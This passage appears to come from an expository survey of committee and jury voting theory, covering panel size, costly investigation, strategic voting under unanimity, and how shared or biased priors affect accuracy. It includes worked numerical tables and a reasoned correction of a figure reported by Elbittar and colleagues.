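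The best size, k*, is the smallest panel that can achieve the highest welfare, which Koriyama and Szentes define as the benefit to the whole population less the members' costs. They prove that k* is either the largest size at which everyone investigates or one more than that. The best size is therefore bounded, contrary to Condorcet's theorem and consistent with Mukhopadhaya's finding that a larger jury may decide worse. But they also prove that every panel larger than k*, even in its worst equilibrium, achieves higher welfare and makes better decisions than a panel of k* − 2.

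Members who decide at random whether to investigate limit the harm from an oversized panel. They randomize only if one more signal is worth exactly its cost on average. If the panel often ended up with very little evidence, another signal would be worth more than its cost, and these members would investigate more often.

For example, suppose each reviewer's evidence varies in strength and points to the right answer two times in three, and reading costs 0.03. In a panel of four, every reviewer would read, and the best panel size is five. The table shows accuracy in symmetric equilibrium when reviewers pool their evidence. For comparison, it also shows the accuracy of reviewers who face the same cost but receive the simple signals used so far, cannot confer, and must vote, tossing a coin if they have not read.

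| Members | Accuracy with pooling | Accuracy with compulsory voting and no pooling |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| 7 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| 9 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| 11 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| 21 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 101 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

With pooling, accuracy levels off at about 0.80 however large the panel becomes. In other equilibria some members always read, and the worst of these equilibria has an accuracy of about 0.79, still above the 0.77 of a panel of three. Without pooling, a panel of nine does better than any panel with pooling, but a panel of 21 does no better than a coin toss. Bhattacharya and colleagues, whose model has the same voting rule, attribute the rise and fall to two opposing effects. An extra member brings evidence but weakens everyone's incentive to gather it, and beyond some size the second effect is stronger.

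The two columns differ so much at 21 members because the signal of a member who alone has read the work is worth more when the panel pools evidence than when it must vote. In the panel that pools evidence, her signal settles the decision, so it is worth 0.167 to her, far more than its cost of 0.03. Investigation can therefore never stop altogether. In the panel that must vote, the other 20 reviewers toss coins, and her vote matters only if they split ten to ten. This happens 17.6% of the time, so her signal is worth 0.029, just below its cost.

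The guarantee therefore depends on members sharing their findings honestly. A member who has not investigated must admit it, because an invented finding would do the same damage as a random vote. Koriyama and Szentes consider honesty a reasonable assumption when members all want the same decision, or when they can show each other their evidence. They do not model the discussion itself, or the possibility that a member who wants the right decision might still hide her idleness to keep up appearances.

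The guarantee also requires that each additional signal be worth less than the one before, and that the percentage drop get smaller as signals accumulate. Koriyama and Szentes show that normally distributed evidence meets this condition if an uninformed panel would be indifferent between the two answers, or if the evidence is precise enough. Signals that take only two equally strong values do not meet it, because a second signal is worth nothing and a third is valuable again. At a cost of 0.05, three reviewers with such signals do best. With 101 reviewers who abstain if they have not read, accuracy is 0.665, slightly below the 0.667 of a single reviewer, so the guarantee fails. Koriyama and Szentes defend their assumption by arguing that real evidence varies in strength, as when one juror leans slightly towards guilt and another is sure of innocence.

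If the assumptions hold, making a panel too small is a worse mistake than making it too large. In Koriyama and Szentes's numerical example, with a population of 100 and a very low cost of investigating, the best size is 12. A panel of all 100 would do better than a panel of ten, while a panel of two or three would do much worse. Koriyama and Szentes suggest making the panel as large as possible if its organiser does not know how good the evidence will be, or if the same panel must decide many different kinds of question.

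### Accuracy and welfare

Accuracy doesn't include what members pay to investigate. Welfare, in its simplest form, is accuracy minus the total cost paid, so it can favour a different panel size. The table uses the earlier example of reviewers with s = 2/3 and a cost of 0.05, who vote by coin toss if they have not read. It counts the benefit of a correct decision once for each person who gains from it, for one, two or three people.

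| Members | Accuracy | Total cost paid | Welfare, one person gains | Welfare, two people gain | Welfare, three people gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.050 | 0.617 | 1.283 | 1.950 |
| 3 | 0.741 | 0.150 | 0.591 | 1.331 | 2.072 |
| 5 | 0.784 | 0.244 | 0.540 | 1.324 | 2.108 |

Five reviewers are the most accurate, but the best panel size depends on how many people the decision affects. If only one person's benefit counts, such as that of a client who reimburses the reviewers for their time, a single reviewer is best. If two people gain, three reviewers are best. If three or more gain, the extra accuracy of five reviewers is worth its cost.

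When a decision affects a very large number of people, the committee members' costs hardly matter. *Eliciting Informed Preferences* (2025) leaves these costs out of welfare for a committee much smaller than the population it represents, which makes accuracy the only goal. *The Condorcet Jury Theorem with Information Acquisition* includes the costs and still finds that welfare increases with committee size if the society is large enough and the cost of precision rises more than proportionally. This result assumes that attending costs nothing. If attendance has a cost and the cost of precision is proportional, the best committee has one member, because extra members would add attendance costs without adding information.

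A larger panel can also leave each voter better off even when it is less accurate. In Martinelli's example with C(x) = x³, a single voter makes certain of the right answer at a cost of 0.125 and is left with 0.875. Three voters share the responsibility and are right only 91% of the time, but each pays 0.032 and is left with 0.879. With 101 voters, accuracy is 95.3% and each pays less than 0.001, so each is left with about 0.95.

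## When everyone starts out expecting the same answer

Reviewers often know something about a submission before they open it. If 70% of the work they receive is sound, each reviewer should start with a prior of 0.7 for acceptance. This is a shared skewed prior, meaning that it favours one answer and all members correctly hold it. Holding it is not prejudice, as mistaking a private hunch for evidence would be. The symbol π denotes the prior probability of A, the favoured answer.

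A skewed prior makes it easier to be right, since a panel that accepts everything is already right 70% of the time. It also makes evidence less valuable.

### When one signal cannot change the decision

Only a signal for B could change the mind of a reviewer who decides alone, because a signal for A confirms what she already expects. A signal for B multiplies the odds of A, π/(1 − π), by (1 − s)/s, and the result is below 1 only if π is less than s. If π is greater than s, she accepts regardless of the signal, so it is worth nothing to her. If π is between 1/2 and s, the signal is worth s − π. With s = 2/3, that is 0.167 at a prior of 1/2, 0.067 at a prior of 0.6, and zero at 2/3 or above.

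Several signals together can still overturn the prior. Signals for A and B cancel one for one, so only the lead matters. Rejecting is the better choice if the signals for B outnumber those for A by m, where

m > ln(π/(1 − π)) / ln(s/(1 − s)).

With s = 2/3 and π = 0.9, the right-hand side is ln 9/ln 2 ≈ 3.17, so the smallest sufficient lead is four. The table gives this lead for other values.

| Prior for A | s = 0.6 | s = 2/3 | s = 0.8 |
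|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 12 | 7 | 4 |

At a prior of 0.9, three reviewers with s = 2/3 cannot improve on accepting everything, even if they read the work for free and pool what they find. If each votes according to their own signal, the majority is right 74.1% of the time, compared with 90% for a panel that accepts everything without reading. A majority vote among thirteen such reviewers is right 89.6% of the time, and it takes fifteen to do better than 90%.

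### Voting as if one's vote decides

Austen-Smith and Banks (1996), in *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, asked whether members with a common aim would really vote as Condorcet's theorem supposes. The argument goes as follows:

1. All members want the right decision, and they would agree on it if they knew the state.
2. Since a member's vote matters only if it is pivotal, she should cast the vote that would be best in that case, although she doesn't know whether it has arisen.
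3. If the others vote as their signals point, being pivotal tells her something about those signals. Under majority rule, half of them favour A and half favour B.
4. She should combine this with the prior and her own signal. If the combined evidence favours A even when her own signal favours B, she should vote for A.

Suppose π = 0.7, s = 2/3 and three reviewers all vote as their signals point. Whenever one reviewer's vote is pivotal, her two colleagues' signals cancel out. Her own signal for B then reduces the odds of A from 7:3 to 7:6, so the work is still more likely to be sound than not, and she should accept it. The same holds for her colleagues, so voting this way is not an equilibrium, even though all three want the same thing.

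In *Commitee decisions*, Laslier and Weibull (2006) distinguish informative voting, which means following one's signal, from sincere voting, which means voting as one would if deciding alone. The reviewer above votes sincerely, since she would also accept if she decided alone, but not informatively. The two kinds of voting are the same as long as one signal can change the mind of a member deciding alone.

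Even then, sincere voting may not be an equilibrium. Suppose the prior is even, and reviewers recognise sound work 70% of the time and unsound work 80% of the time, the strengths that Laslier and Weibull use in one of their examples. An even split among colleagues is then more likely if the work is sound, because each pair of opposing signals multiplies the odds that it is sound by (0.7 × 0.3)/(0.2 × 0.8) = 1.31. A single signal that the work is unsound multiplies those odds by 0.3/0.8 = 0.375. On a panel of seven, a pivotal reviewer with such a signal has three opposing pairs among her colleagues, which leaves odds of 0.85 to 1, so she should reject. On a panel of nine there are four pairs and the odds are 1.11 to 1, so she should accept work that she would have rejected on her own.

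Laslier and Weibull prove that if the two kinds of signal differ in reliability at all, sincere voting stops being an equilibrium under majority rule once the panel is large enough. Their result generalises a theorem of Austen-Smith and Banks, who concluded that rational choice theory had yet to justify the claim that majorities always do better than individuals.

When members have the same competence, prior and aims, informative voting is an equilibrium exactly when the voting rule is the best one for panels that vote informatively. *Which Voting Rules Elicit Informative Voting?* (Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich, 2002) gives a short argument for half of this result, that informative voting is an equilibrium under the best rule. Suppose that under this rule a member could improve the panel's decisions by voting A whenever her signal favoured B. The organiser could then get the same improvement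 by counting her votes for B as votes for A. That would be a better rule, which contradicts the assumption that the original rule was the best.

In the example with nine reviewers, the best rule accepts a submission with only four votes in favour. With π = 0.7 and three equally reliable reviewers, the best rule rejects only if all three vote to reject. Under either rule, each reviewer does best by following her own signal.

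Changing the number of votes required is not always enough when members differ in ability. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich describe a panel of two, an expert who is always right and a colleague who is very nearly so, choosing between two answers, one slightly more likely than the other. The best rule that counts both votes equally adopts the more likely answer when they disagree. Under this rule, the colleague should ignore her evidence and always vote for the less likely answer. The panel then always adopts the expert's answer, because the votes tie when the expert favours the more likely answer and agree when the expert favours the other. If the rule gave the expert's vote its proper weight, the colleague would not need to vote this way.

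Such problems arise only when there is some asymmetry between the answers. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich show that following one's signal is rational if the prior, the reliability of the signals, the losses from the two errors and the voting rule are all symmetric between the answers.

### Three reviewers who know that most work is sound

The reviewers with π = 0.7 and s = 2/3 can decide in several ways. In the table, we assume for now that all three have read the submission.

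| How the panel decides | Sound work accepted | Unsound work rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 100% | 0% | 0.700 |
| Majority rule, all follow their signals | 74.1% | 74.1% | 0.741 |
| Majority rule, one always accepts | 88.9% | 44.4% | 0.756 |
| Reject only if all three signals favour B | 96.3% | 29.6% | 0.763 |

Under majority rule, the panel is more accurate if one reviewer ignores her evidence and always votes to accept. The panel can then reject only when the other two both vote to reject, which better suits the prior. The last rule also makes rejection harder, but it uses all three signals, so it does best.

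It also gives the third reviewer almost no reason to read. Suppose she votes to reject without reading the submission, even though she expects it to be sound. Under this rule, a vote to reject leaves the decision to her two colleagues, while a vote to accept would settle it. The panel then rejects whenever both of their signals favour B, and its accuracy is 0.756, compared with 0.763 if she reads. Reading gains her 0.0074, exactly a tenth of what it gained on a panel of three with an even prior, so she won't read if it costs her more than that.

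The gain is small because her signal matters only when both colleagues have found reasons to reject and she has found a reason to accept, which happens about 10% of the time. The odds that the work is sound are then 7 to 6, so accepting it is right only slightly more often than rejecting it.

Members can therefore still free-ride under a rule suited to the prior. The rule gives them a reason to vote honestly on their evidence, but not necessarily to gather it. The third reading is worth 0.022 to the whole panel, so a member who skips it is free-riding if it costs 0.015, but not if it costs 0.05.

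The value of one more reading depends on how many others there are. The next table gives the accuracy of a panel's best possible decision when everyone reads, and the gain from the last reading.

| Reviewers | Accuracy, even prior | Gain from last reading | Accuracy, π = 0.7 | Gain from last reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.167 | 0.700 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0 | 0.756 | 0.056 |
| 3 | 0.741 | 0.074 | 0.763 | 0.007 |
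| 4 | 0.741 | 0 | 0.800 | 0.037 |
| 5 | 0.790 | 0.049 | 0.807 | 0.007 |
| 6 | 0.790 | 0 | 0.834 | 0.027 |
| 7 | 0.827 | 0.037 | 0.840 | 0.005 |

When both answers start out equally likely, panels with an odd number of members are the useful ones. With π = 0.7, rejection requires a lead of two votes, and a panel with an even number of members can produce exactly that margin. On a panel of four that rejects when at least three members vote to reject, all four reviewers would be willing to read at a cost of 0.03. On a panel of three or five, at least one reviewer would do better to skip the reading at that cost.

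The zero in the first row may matter more than the small gains further down. With an even prior, a reviewer who expects nobody else to read has the strongest reason to read. With π = 0.7, a reviewer who reads alone gains nothing, so if everyone accepts without reading, nobody has a reason to start. At a cost of 0.05, there is also an equilibrium in which two reviewers read and the third votes to reject unread, with an accuracy of 0.756. But each of the two gains only 0.056 from reading, and only if the other also reads, so she needs to be at least 90% sure that the other will. Designers of systems in which participants check each other's work use the term "verifier's dilemma" for an extreme form of this problem, in which almost everything is valid and checking is seldom worth the effort.

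Li and Suen (2009), in *Decision-making in Committees*, suggest that a committee should require more evidence for its favoured option than it would think necessary after seeing the evidence. This gives members more reason to look for evidence. They think it explains why some committees seem too cautious about proposals they like. The remedy depends on applying the rule to the evidence itself, because members can undo it when the panel counts only votes. For the three reviewers, majority rule requires more support for acceptance than the prior warrants, but one of them can offset this by accepting everything unread. In Persico's committee model, the choice of voting rule is also a way to influence how much members investigate.

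### When one mistake is worse than the other

Even if both answers are equally likely, members may behave as if one of them were favoured, because they consider one mistake worse than the other. Laslier and Weibull combine the two considerations in a single number:

weighted odds of A = π/(1 − π) × (cost of wrongly choosing B / cost of wrongly choosing A).

A member should choose A when these odds, multiplied by the likelihood ratios of the signals, exceed 1. Li and Suen use the inverse of the same ratio. Only the product matters for the choice, so we cannot tell from a member's votes whether she expects A or is just very worried about rejecting it by mistake.

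Laslier and Weibull's example is a juror who thinks guilt and innocence equally likely and considers it twice as bad to convict an innocent defendant as to acquit a guilty one. She starts with weighted odds of 2 to 1 for acquittal, like someone with a prior of 2/3 on innocence. If her signal is right 60% of the time, evidence of guilt reduces these odds only to 4 to 3. She would acquit whichever signal she received, so if she decides alone, she gains nothing from listening to the evidence.

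A difference in harm between the two kinds of error can also offset the prior. If 70% of submissions are sound but accepting unsound work is 7/3 times as harmful as rejecting sound work, the weighted odds are even and majority rule is best again. On a panel of three, the third reading then reduces the expected harm by 0.104 times the harm of a wrong rejection. So a panel that rarely sees unsound work may still have good reason to look for it if accepting it is harmful enough.

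Members and the person who sets the rule may weigh the errors differently. Kattwinkel and Winter (2026), in *Optimal Decision Mechanisms for Committees*, consider nine jurors with s = 2/3 who would convict if at least three of their nine signals indicated guilt, while the lawmaker would require five. Suppose the law requires five votes to convict. If the others vote according to their signals, a juror whose own signal indicates innocence is pivotal only when four of them have signals of guilt. That is more than the three he needs, so he votes to convict too, and the lawmaker can no longer infer the jurors' signals from their votes.

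Kattwinkel and Winter prove that the lawmaker can get the ideal decisions only if both sides would require the same number of signals. Otherwise, the best rule convicts when the number of votes for conviction falls within an interval. If the disagreement is large enough, any optimal rule that responds to the votes at all must sometimes acquit because too many jurors voted to convict. A juror who falsely votes to convict then risks pushing the total over the upper limit and causing the acquittal he wanted to avoid. Kattwinkel and Winter cite a precedent in the Talmud, which required judges to acquit a defendant in a capital case if they unanimously found him guilty.

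Skewed priors and unequal concern about the two errors matter less for the choice of voting rule as the panel grows. The less favoured answer needs to lead by a fixed number of votes, which is a smaller share of the total in a larger panel. With s = 2/3 and π = 0.9, a panel of five should reject only if it is unanimous, while a panel of 101 should reject if the vote is at least 53 to 48. Laslier and Weibull prove that when the two kinds of signal are equally reliable, the best required share approaches one half as the panel grows, provided the strength of members' feelings about each error stays within fixed bounds.

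### Unanimous verdicts

William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer, and *Feddersen and Pesendorfer meet Ellsberg* describes a higher voting hurdle for conviction as a natural response to his maxim. If guilt and innocence are equally likely and s = 2/3, the weighted odds of 10 to 1 require a lead of only four signals, so a jury of twelve should convict on eight votes. Unanimity, which many people would expect to protect the innocent, is therefore not the best rule for such a jury, and its members have a reason not to vote as their signals point.

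Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, worked out what jurors would do instead. In their model, a single vote to acquit is enough for acquittal, so a juror with a signal of innocence is pivotal only if all eleven others vote to convict. If those eleven were following their signals, the odds of guilt would be 1,024 to 1 even after counting her own signal, so she should vote to convict.

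Yet if everyone always voted to convict, the eleven votes would tell her nothing. In the symmetric equilibrium in which votes still carry information, jurors with a signal of guilt always vote to convict, and those with a signal of innocence do so with probability y. The value of y must leave the latter indifferent. If both errors are equally bad and the prior is even, this means

(1 − s)/s × [(s + (1 − s)y) / ((1 − s) + sy)]^(n − 1) = 1.

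The term in square brackets is the likelihood ratio of a single vote to convict. For twelve jurors with s = 2/3, y is 0.83. The table compares the resulting errors with those under majority rule, where a coin flip settles ties.

| Jurors | Unanimity: chance of convicting the innocent | Unanimity: chance of acquitting the guilty | Majority rule: chance of either error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.4% | 53.7% | 25.9% |
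| 6 | 21.0% | 51.8% | 21.0% |
| 12 | 23.1% | 50.9% | 12.2% |
| Limit | 25.0% | 50.0% | 0% |

If all twelve jurors followed their signals under unanimity, they would convict an innocent defendant about twice in a million trials. Jurors who vote strategically do so almost one time in four, and more often as the jury grows. Feddersen and Pesendorfer found that under rules requiring a fixed share of votes below 100%, the chances of convicting the innocent and of acquitting the guilty both approach zero as the jury grows.

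How bad unanimity is depends on how the jurors weigh wrongful convictions against wrongful acquittals. They might agree with Blackstone that convicting an innocent defendant is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one. In that case, the same calculation for twelve jurors gives a 0.3% chance of convicting an innocent defendant under unanimity, compared with 1.9% if they follow their signals under the eight-vote rule. But under unanimity the jury also acquits 92% of guilty defendants, compared with 37% under the eight-vote rule. By the jurors' own weighting, unanimity is only slightly better than never convicting anyone.

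Signals are free in this model, and each juror would do equally well without hers. A juror with a signal of innocence is indifferent between her two votes, so she loses nothing by always voting to convict without listening. If listening has a tiny cost, each juror listens with a probability of about 17% and otherwise votes to convict. On average, only two of the twelve jurors then listen, but the jury makes almost the same errors as before.

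The model leaves out two features of real trials: a split jury usually leads to a mistrial rather than an acquittal, and jurors talk before they vote. Prosecutors may retry the case after a mistrial. When mistrials are possible, a juror with a signal of innocence is also pivotal when all the others vote to acquit, and a vote to convict would then prevent a well-supported acquittal. Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) adds each feature to the model and identifies general conditions under which sincere voting is an equilibrium. Under those conditions, unanimity produces fewer errors than any other rule.

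Discussion helps most when jurors have the same aims. According to Li and Suen's summary of Coughlan's later work, jurors reveal everything they know in a straw poll before the vote if their preferences are identical, whatever the voting rule, but not if their preferences are known to differ. Laslier and Weibull find that small differences do no harm as long as jurors always agree on how many signals justify a conviction. They also point out that a straw poll can fail even among like-minded jurors, because there is always another equilibrium in which nobody's vote carries information.

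*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey, 2000) reports that many laboratory participants voted for the equivalent of conviction under unanimity when their own signal indicated innocence, roughly as the theory predicts. Group decisions matched the theory less well.

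## When members trust their own hunches

Reviewers who expect sound work because 70% of submissions are sound have a good reason for their prior. But suppose only half of submissions are sound, and a reviewer who has not yet opened the file puts the probability at 0.7 because she has a feeling that this one is good. She has a private biased prior, which is a mistaken prior that comes from treating a hunch as evidence. The symbol β stands for the distance between her prior and the correct one, here 0.2, and b stands for the share of members who have such a prior.

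### Four reasons for the same vote

A member with a private biased prior can cast the same vote as one with a correct but skewed prior, a preference for one outcome, or a biased signal. For example, four reviewers, each at a different journal, might all vote to accept a submission, each for a different one of these reasons.

| Reason for accepting | Share of submissions that are sound | Reviewer's prior | What the reading favours | How often accepting is right in such cases |
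|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct skewed prior | 70% | 0.7 | Rejection | 54% |
| Private biased prior | 50% | 0.7 | Rejection | 33% |
| Preference for accepting | 50% | 0.5 | Rejection | 33% |
| Biased signal | 50% | 0.5 | Acceptance | 60% |

In the first three rows, the reading is right two times in three. As before, the reviewer with the correct skewed prior has odds of 7:6 that the work is sound, so she accepts. The reviewer with the hunch does the same calculation from a false prior. The reviewer with the preference knows that the work is probably unsound, but she considers rejecting sound work 7/3 times as bad as accepting unsound work, so her weighted odds are 7:6 in favor of accepting.

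The reviewer with the biased signal relies on a summary tool that often leaves out failed tests. Her reading favours acceptance for 90% of sound submissions and 60% of unsound ones. This time it does, so her odds that the submission is sound are 3:2.

An organiser who sees only the votes cannot tell these reviewers apart, but they need different remedies. The reviewer with the hunch would do better to follow the journal's record, and the one with the biased signal needs a better tool. The reviewer with the preference is making the best choice by her own standards, even though accepting is wrong two times in three.

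### An equilibrium with mistaken priors

Elbittar and colleagues added private biased priors to their model of members with differing costs. They call the result a subjective beliefs equilibrium. It works as follows:

1. Both answers are equally likely, so the correct prior is 1/2. A member holds this prior with probability 1 − b. She has a prior of 1/2 + β for A with probability b/2, and of 1/2 − β with probability b/2. These hunches have no connection with the right answer.
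2. As in the original model, each member sees her own cost before deciding whether to investigate, and she may abstain.
3. She knows how often her colleagues are biased and how biased members behave. But she learns nothing from other people's hunches, and keeps her own even though she knows that some colleagues have the opposite one.
4. She chooses the plan that is best according to her own prior. If that prior is 1/2 + ε, where ε is 0, β or −β, she maximises (1/2 + ε) × (her expected payoff if A is right) + (1/2 − ε) × (her expected payoff if B is right).
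5. The members are in equilibrium if each one's plan is best in this sense, given the plans of the others.

If b is zero, this is the ordinary equilibrium described earlier.

Elbittar and colleagues prove in their 2014 working paper that small hunches do not change that equilibrium. A member who abstains leaves the decision to colleagues who may have investigated. If she votes instead, she may cancel a one-vote lead based on a real signal, and a weak hunch does not justify that risk. In their example with three members and s = 2/3, an uninformed member prefers voting to abstaining only if her prior is at least about 0.57.

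A member with a strong hunch votes without investigating. If her prior for A is 0.7, she would ignore a signal for B even if it were free. She is also willing to cancel a colleague's one-vote lead for B, because she trusts her hunch more than the one signal behind that lead.

This behaviour depends on signals being weak. Elbittar and colleagues point out that if a signal revealed the answer with certainty, even a strongly biased member would pay for it if the cost was low enough. She would also have reason to leave the decision to colleagues who might have bought one.

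### When half of the members are biased

In their example under majority rule, b is 1/2 and β is 1/5, so a member's prior for A is 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. As before, s is 2/3 and costs are spread uniformly between 0 and 0.1. Biased members vote on their hunches, and unbiased members investigate if their cost is below a cutoff and otherwise abstain.

The cutoff formula needs an extra part, because a signal can now be valuable even when the other votes do not tie:

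c* = q × T + (s/2) × L₋ − ((1 − s)/2) × L₊.

T is the probability that the other members' votes tie, L₊ is the probability that the right answer leads by one vote among them, and L₋ is the probability that it trails by one. This formula comes from the appendix of the published version. It reproduces the cutoffs that Elbittar and colleagues report, while the formula in the main text does not.

| | Three members, none biased | Three members, half biased | Seven members, none biased | Seven members, half biased |
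|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost cutoff | 0.056 | 0.076 | 0.039 | 0.048 |
| Share of unbiased members investigating | 56% | 76% | 39% | 48% |
| Share of all members investigating | 56% | 38% | 39% | 24% |
| Chance that a member votes for the right answer | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| Chance that a member votes for the wrong answer | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| Chance that a member abstains | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.61 | 0.26 |

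Unbiased members investigate more than they would on a panel without hunches because their colleagues' votes are less informative. If nobody votes on a hunch, a one-vote lead rests on a real signal, and a member who finds an opposing signal gains nothing by voting to create a tie.

When half of the members are biased, the lead may not be based on any evidence. On a panel of three, if one member votes and another abstains, the vote is right only 57% of the time. If the third member is unbiased and her signal contradicts that vote, the chance that it is right falls to 40%. She can then raise the panel's accuracy to 50% by forcing a coin toss.

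On the panel of three, hunches also make her two colleagues more likely to tie (39% instead of 33%), since two members who vote at random often disagree. On the panel of seven, hunches make the other six members less likely to tie (18% instead of 23%), so the cutoff rises there only because one-vote leads have become so unreliable.

Total investigation falls because the biased half of the panel does none. On a panel of three, the unbiased half cannot make up for this, because even if all of them investigated, the overall share investigating would be 50%, below the 56% on a panel without bias.

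### A reported figure that does not fit the model

Without biased members, a panel's accuracy rises from 0.665 with three members to 0.706 with seven. With half the members biased, it falls from 0.60 to 0.51, according to the working paper, which describes the larger panel as no better than a coin toss. Elbittar and colleagues kept both numbers in the published version but changed the description to "little better than a coin toss".

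The reported accuracy of 0.51 for seven members appears to be wrong. With the vote probabilities in the table, the right answer wins outright with probability 0.515 and the votes tie with probability 0.165. The coin toss settles half of those ties correctly, which adds 0.082 and brings accuracy to 0.597. The reported figure is close to the probability of an outright win, so the calculation may have left out ties. The same method gives 0.595 for three members, in line with the reported 0.60.

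The corrected figures show no fall in accuracy as the panel grows from three members to seven, contrary to what Elbittar and colleagues report. Private hunches cancel the benefit of the four extra members but do not reduce the panel's accuracy to chance.

Biased members reduce accuracy both by not investigating and by voting on their hunches. If the biased half of a panel of seven abstained and the unbiased half investigated as often as before, accuracy would be 0.660. The lack of investigation therefore accounts for 0.046 of the fall from 0.706, and the votes cast on hunches account for the remaining 0.063.

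The damage is greater on large panels. With 101 members, the same equations give an accuracy of about 0.63, compared with 0.87 when nobody is biased. As the panel grows further, accuracy approaches only about 0.66, slightly less than that of a single unbiased reviewer who has read the work. The number of votes cast on hunches grows in proportion to the panel, and the investigators' lead grows no faster than the noise from those votes. Martinelli's voters are in a similar position when the cost of accuracy is x², although none of them is biased.

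These results assume that hunches contain no information. An experienced reviewer's first impression may contain some, in which case her uninformed vote does less harm. If hunches on the panel of seven were right 55% of the time and members investigated as much as before, accuracy would be about 0.66.

Under unanimity, hunches bring the panel of seven much closer to chance. In the version that Elbittar and colleagues study, the panel chooses A unless every member votes for B. With half of the members biased, 22% investigate on a panel of three and accuracy is 0.55. On a panel of seven, 8% investigate and accuracy is 0.51. Here the reported 0.51 does follow from their formula. A single member with a hunch for A decides the outcome, and a panel of seven has at least one such member 87% of the time. Other members' evidence for B then makes no difference, so they have little reason to gather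 any.

### The dispute over differing priors

Many economists would object that rational people with the same facts cannot hold different priors. Game theory usually assumes a common prior, so people disagree only because they have different information. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* calls this position the Harsanyi doctrine, after the economist John Harsanyi, and quotes Robert Aumann's 1987 remark that most of the literature on differing information assumes common priors, openly or implicitly.

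Aumann showed in 1976 that two people cannot disagree if they start from the same prior and their conclusions are common knowledge between them (both know them, both know that the other knows them, and so on). A reviewer who believes that a submission is sound with probability 0.7 and learns that an equally able colleague says 0.5 should wonder what the colleague knows, and the colleague should do the same. They would keep revising their views until they agreed. *Rationality Requires Common Priors* explains that whether disagreement can be rational depends heavily on the assumption that people share a prior, because people with different priors can easily disagree. Davis and Dixon-Luinenburg, in *Common Priors*, defend the assumption by arguing that it would be strange if rational beliefs depended on arbitrary features that a person started with.

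The hunches in the voting model look arbitrary in this way. A biased member knows that other biased members are as likely to favour B as A, so on average at least half of their hunches must be mistaken. She trusts her own hunch more than theirs, though she has no reason to think it came from a better source.

Elbittar and colleagues attribute biased priors to overconfidence, and do not claim that members are right to trust their hunches. They suggest that members may see patterns in earlier rounds that have no bearing on the current one. They cite an experiment by Nyarko and Schotter (2002) in which players asked to predict an opponent's next move often gave extreme predictions, even though the actual frequencies were close to 50:50. If people think like this, a model of how they vote should allow for it, whether or not it is rational.

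Under this reply, the model's biased members are naive about their own hunches but correctly anticipate how often colleagues will investigate, abstain or guess. Someone overconfident enough to trust a groundless hunch might well misjudge colleagues' behavior too.

Economists disagree about whether people must share a common prior. In *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, Morris (1995) asks why economists accept personal tastes but resist personal probabilities, when Leonard Savage's theory of rational choice derives both separately for each person.

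It can also be hard to tell from people's beliefs whether their priors differ. Suppose that people have different priors but agree on which states are possible. Lipman (2003) proves in *Finite Order Implications of Common Priors* that, for any fixed number of levels, some model with a common prior gives them exactly the same beliefs about the facts, about each other's beliefs, and so on up to that level. A disagreement on a panel could therefore reflect private information that nobody has mentioned. But if everyone knows that a fair coin determined the right answer, a member who has no further information and puts the probability of one answer at 0.7 is mistaken.

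### Small differences in payoff

Elbittar and colleagues offer another interpretation for readers who are uncomfortable with differing priors. Members could all have the correct prior but care slightly more about being right when one particular answer is correct. The researchers say that small random differences in payoff lead to similar predictions and have long been used in models of voting. But they object that these differences have no obvious source, whereas overconfidence could explain mistaken beliefs.

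By the formula for weighted odds, a prior of 0.7 for A has the same effect as an even prior with payoffs of 1.4 for correctly choosing A and 0.6 for correctly choosing B, which is not a small difference.

Slight preferences could explain uninformed voting but not a refusal to investigate when it costs almost nothing. On the panel of three where half of the members are biased, an uninformed member would rather vote than abstain if her prior differed from 1/2 by as little as 0.015, which corresponds to payoffs of 1.03 and 0.97. For her to refuse even a free signal, it would have to differ by about 0.18, which corresponds to payoffs of 1.36 and 0.64.

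Accuracy is the same whether a member's bias is a mistaken belief or a preference, but the remedy differs. In principle, information can correct a mistaken belief, but it gives a member with a preference no reason to change what she wants. In practice, mistaken beliefs can also persist. MS2Discovery's *The Dark Side of the Vote*, a notice for a lecture by the political scientist Rebecca Morton, describes an experiment in which voters learned how successful policy choices had been elsewhere. In theory this should have removed their bias, but it did not.

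### Disagreement that encourages investigation

Strongly biased panel members do not investigate because a signal would not change their own vote and they cannot show it to anyone else. In other settings, disagreement can make people more eager for evidence.

Che and Kartik (2009), in *Opinions as Incentives*, study an adviser who wants the same decision as the person she advises but starts from a different prior. They find that a greater difference of opinion gives her more reason to gather evidence, partly because she hopes to persuade. Suppose she puts the probability of A at 0.7 and the decision-maker puts it at 0.5. She thinks a signal with s = 2/3 will probably favour A, and expects it to raise the decision-maker's probability to 0.52 on average, while the decision-maker expects no change on average. But an adviser with a greater difference of opinion also reveals less of what she finds.

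Disagreement about payoffs can have a similar effect when a group votes on whether to obtain information that everyone will see. *The Role of Information in Collective Decisions* (Figueroa, Guerra and Silva, 2026) gives the example of Jane, who must choose between the status quo, which pays her nothing, and a change that pays her 6 or −1 with equal probability. If she decides alone without further information, she chooses the change and expects 2.5. Knowing in advance what the change would pay her would raise this to 3, so the information is worth 0.5 to her.

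Now suppose Jane votes with two colleagues who would both keep the status quo if they learned nothing more. Once they know the state, one of them always agrees with her. The information now raises her expected payoff from 0 to 3, so it is worth six times as much as when she decides alone. If her colleagues would instead vote for the change whenever it was bad for her, the information would be worth nothing to her.

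Figueroa and colleagues prove that, compared with when they decide alone, members are more willing to vote for information the more they disagree with the group's likely decision before getting it and the less they expect to disagree afterwards. Their experiment supports this when the information could change a participant's own preferred choice, but is inconclusive when it could not.

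## What people do in laboratory panels

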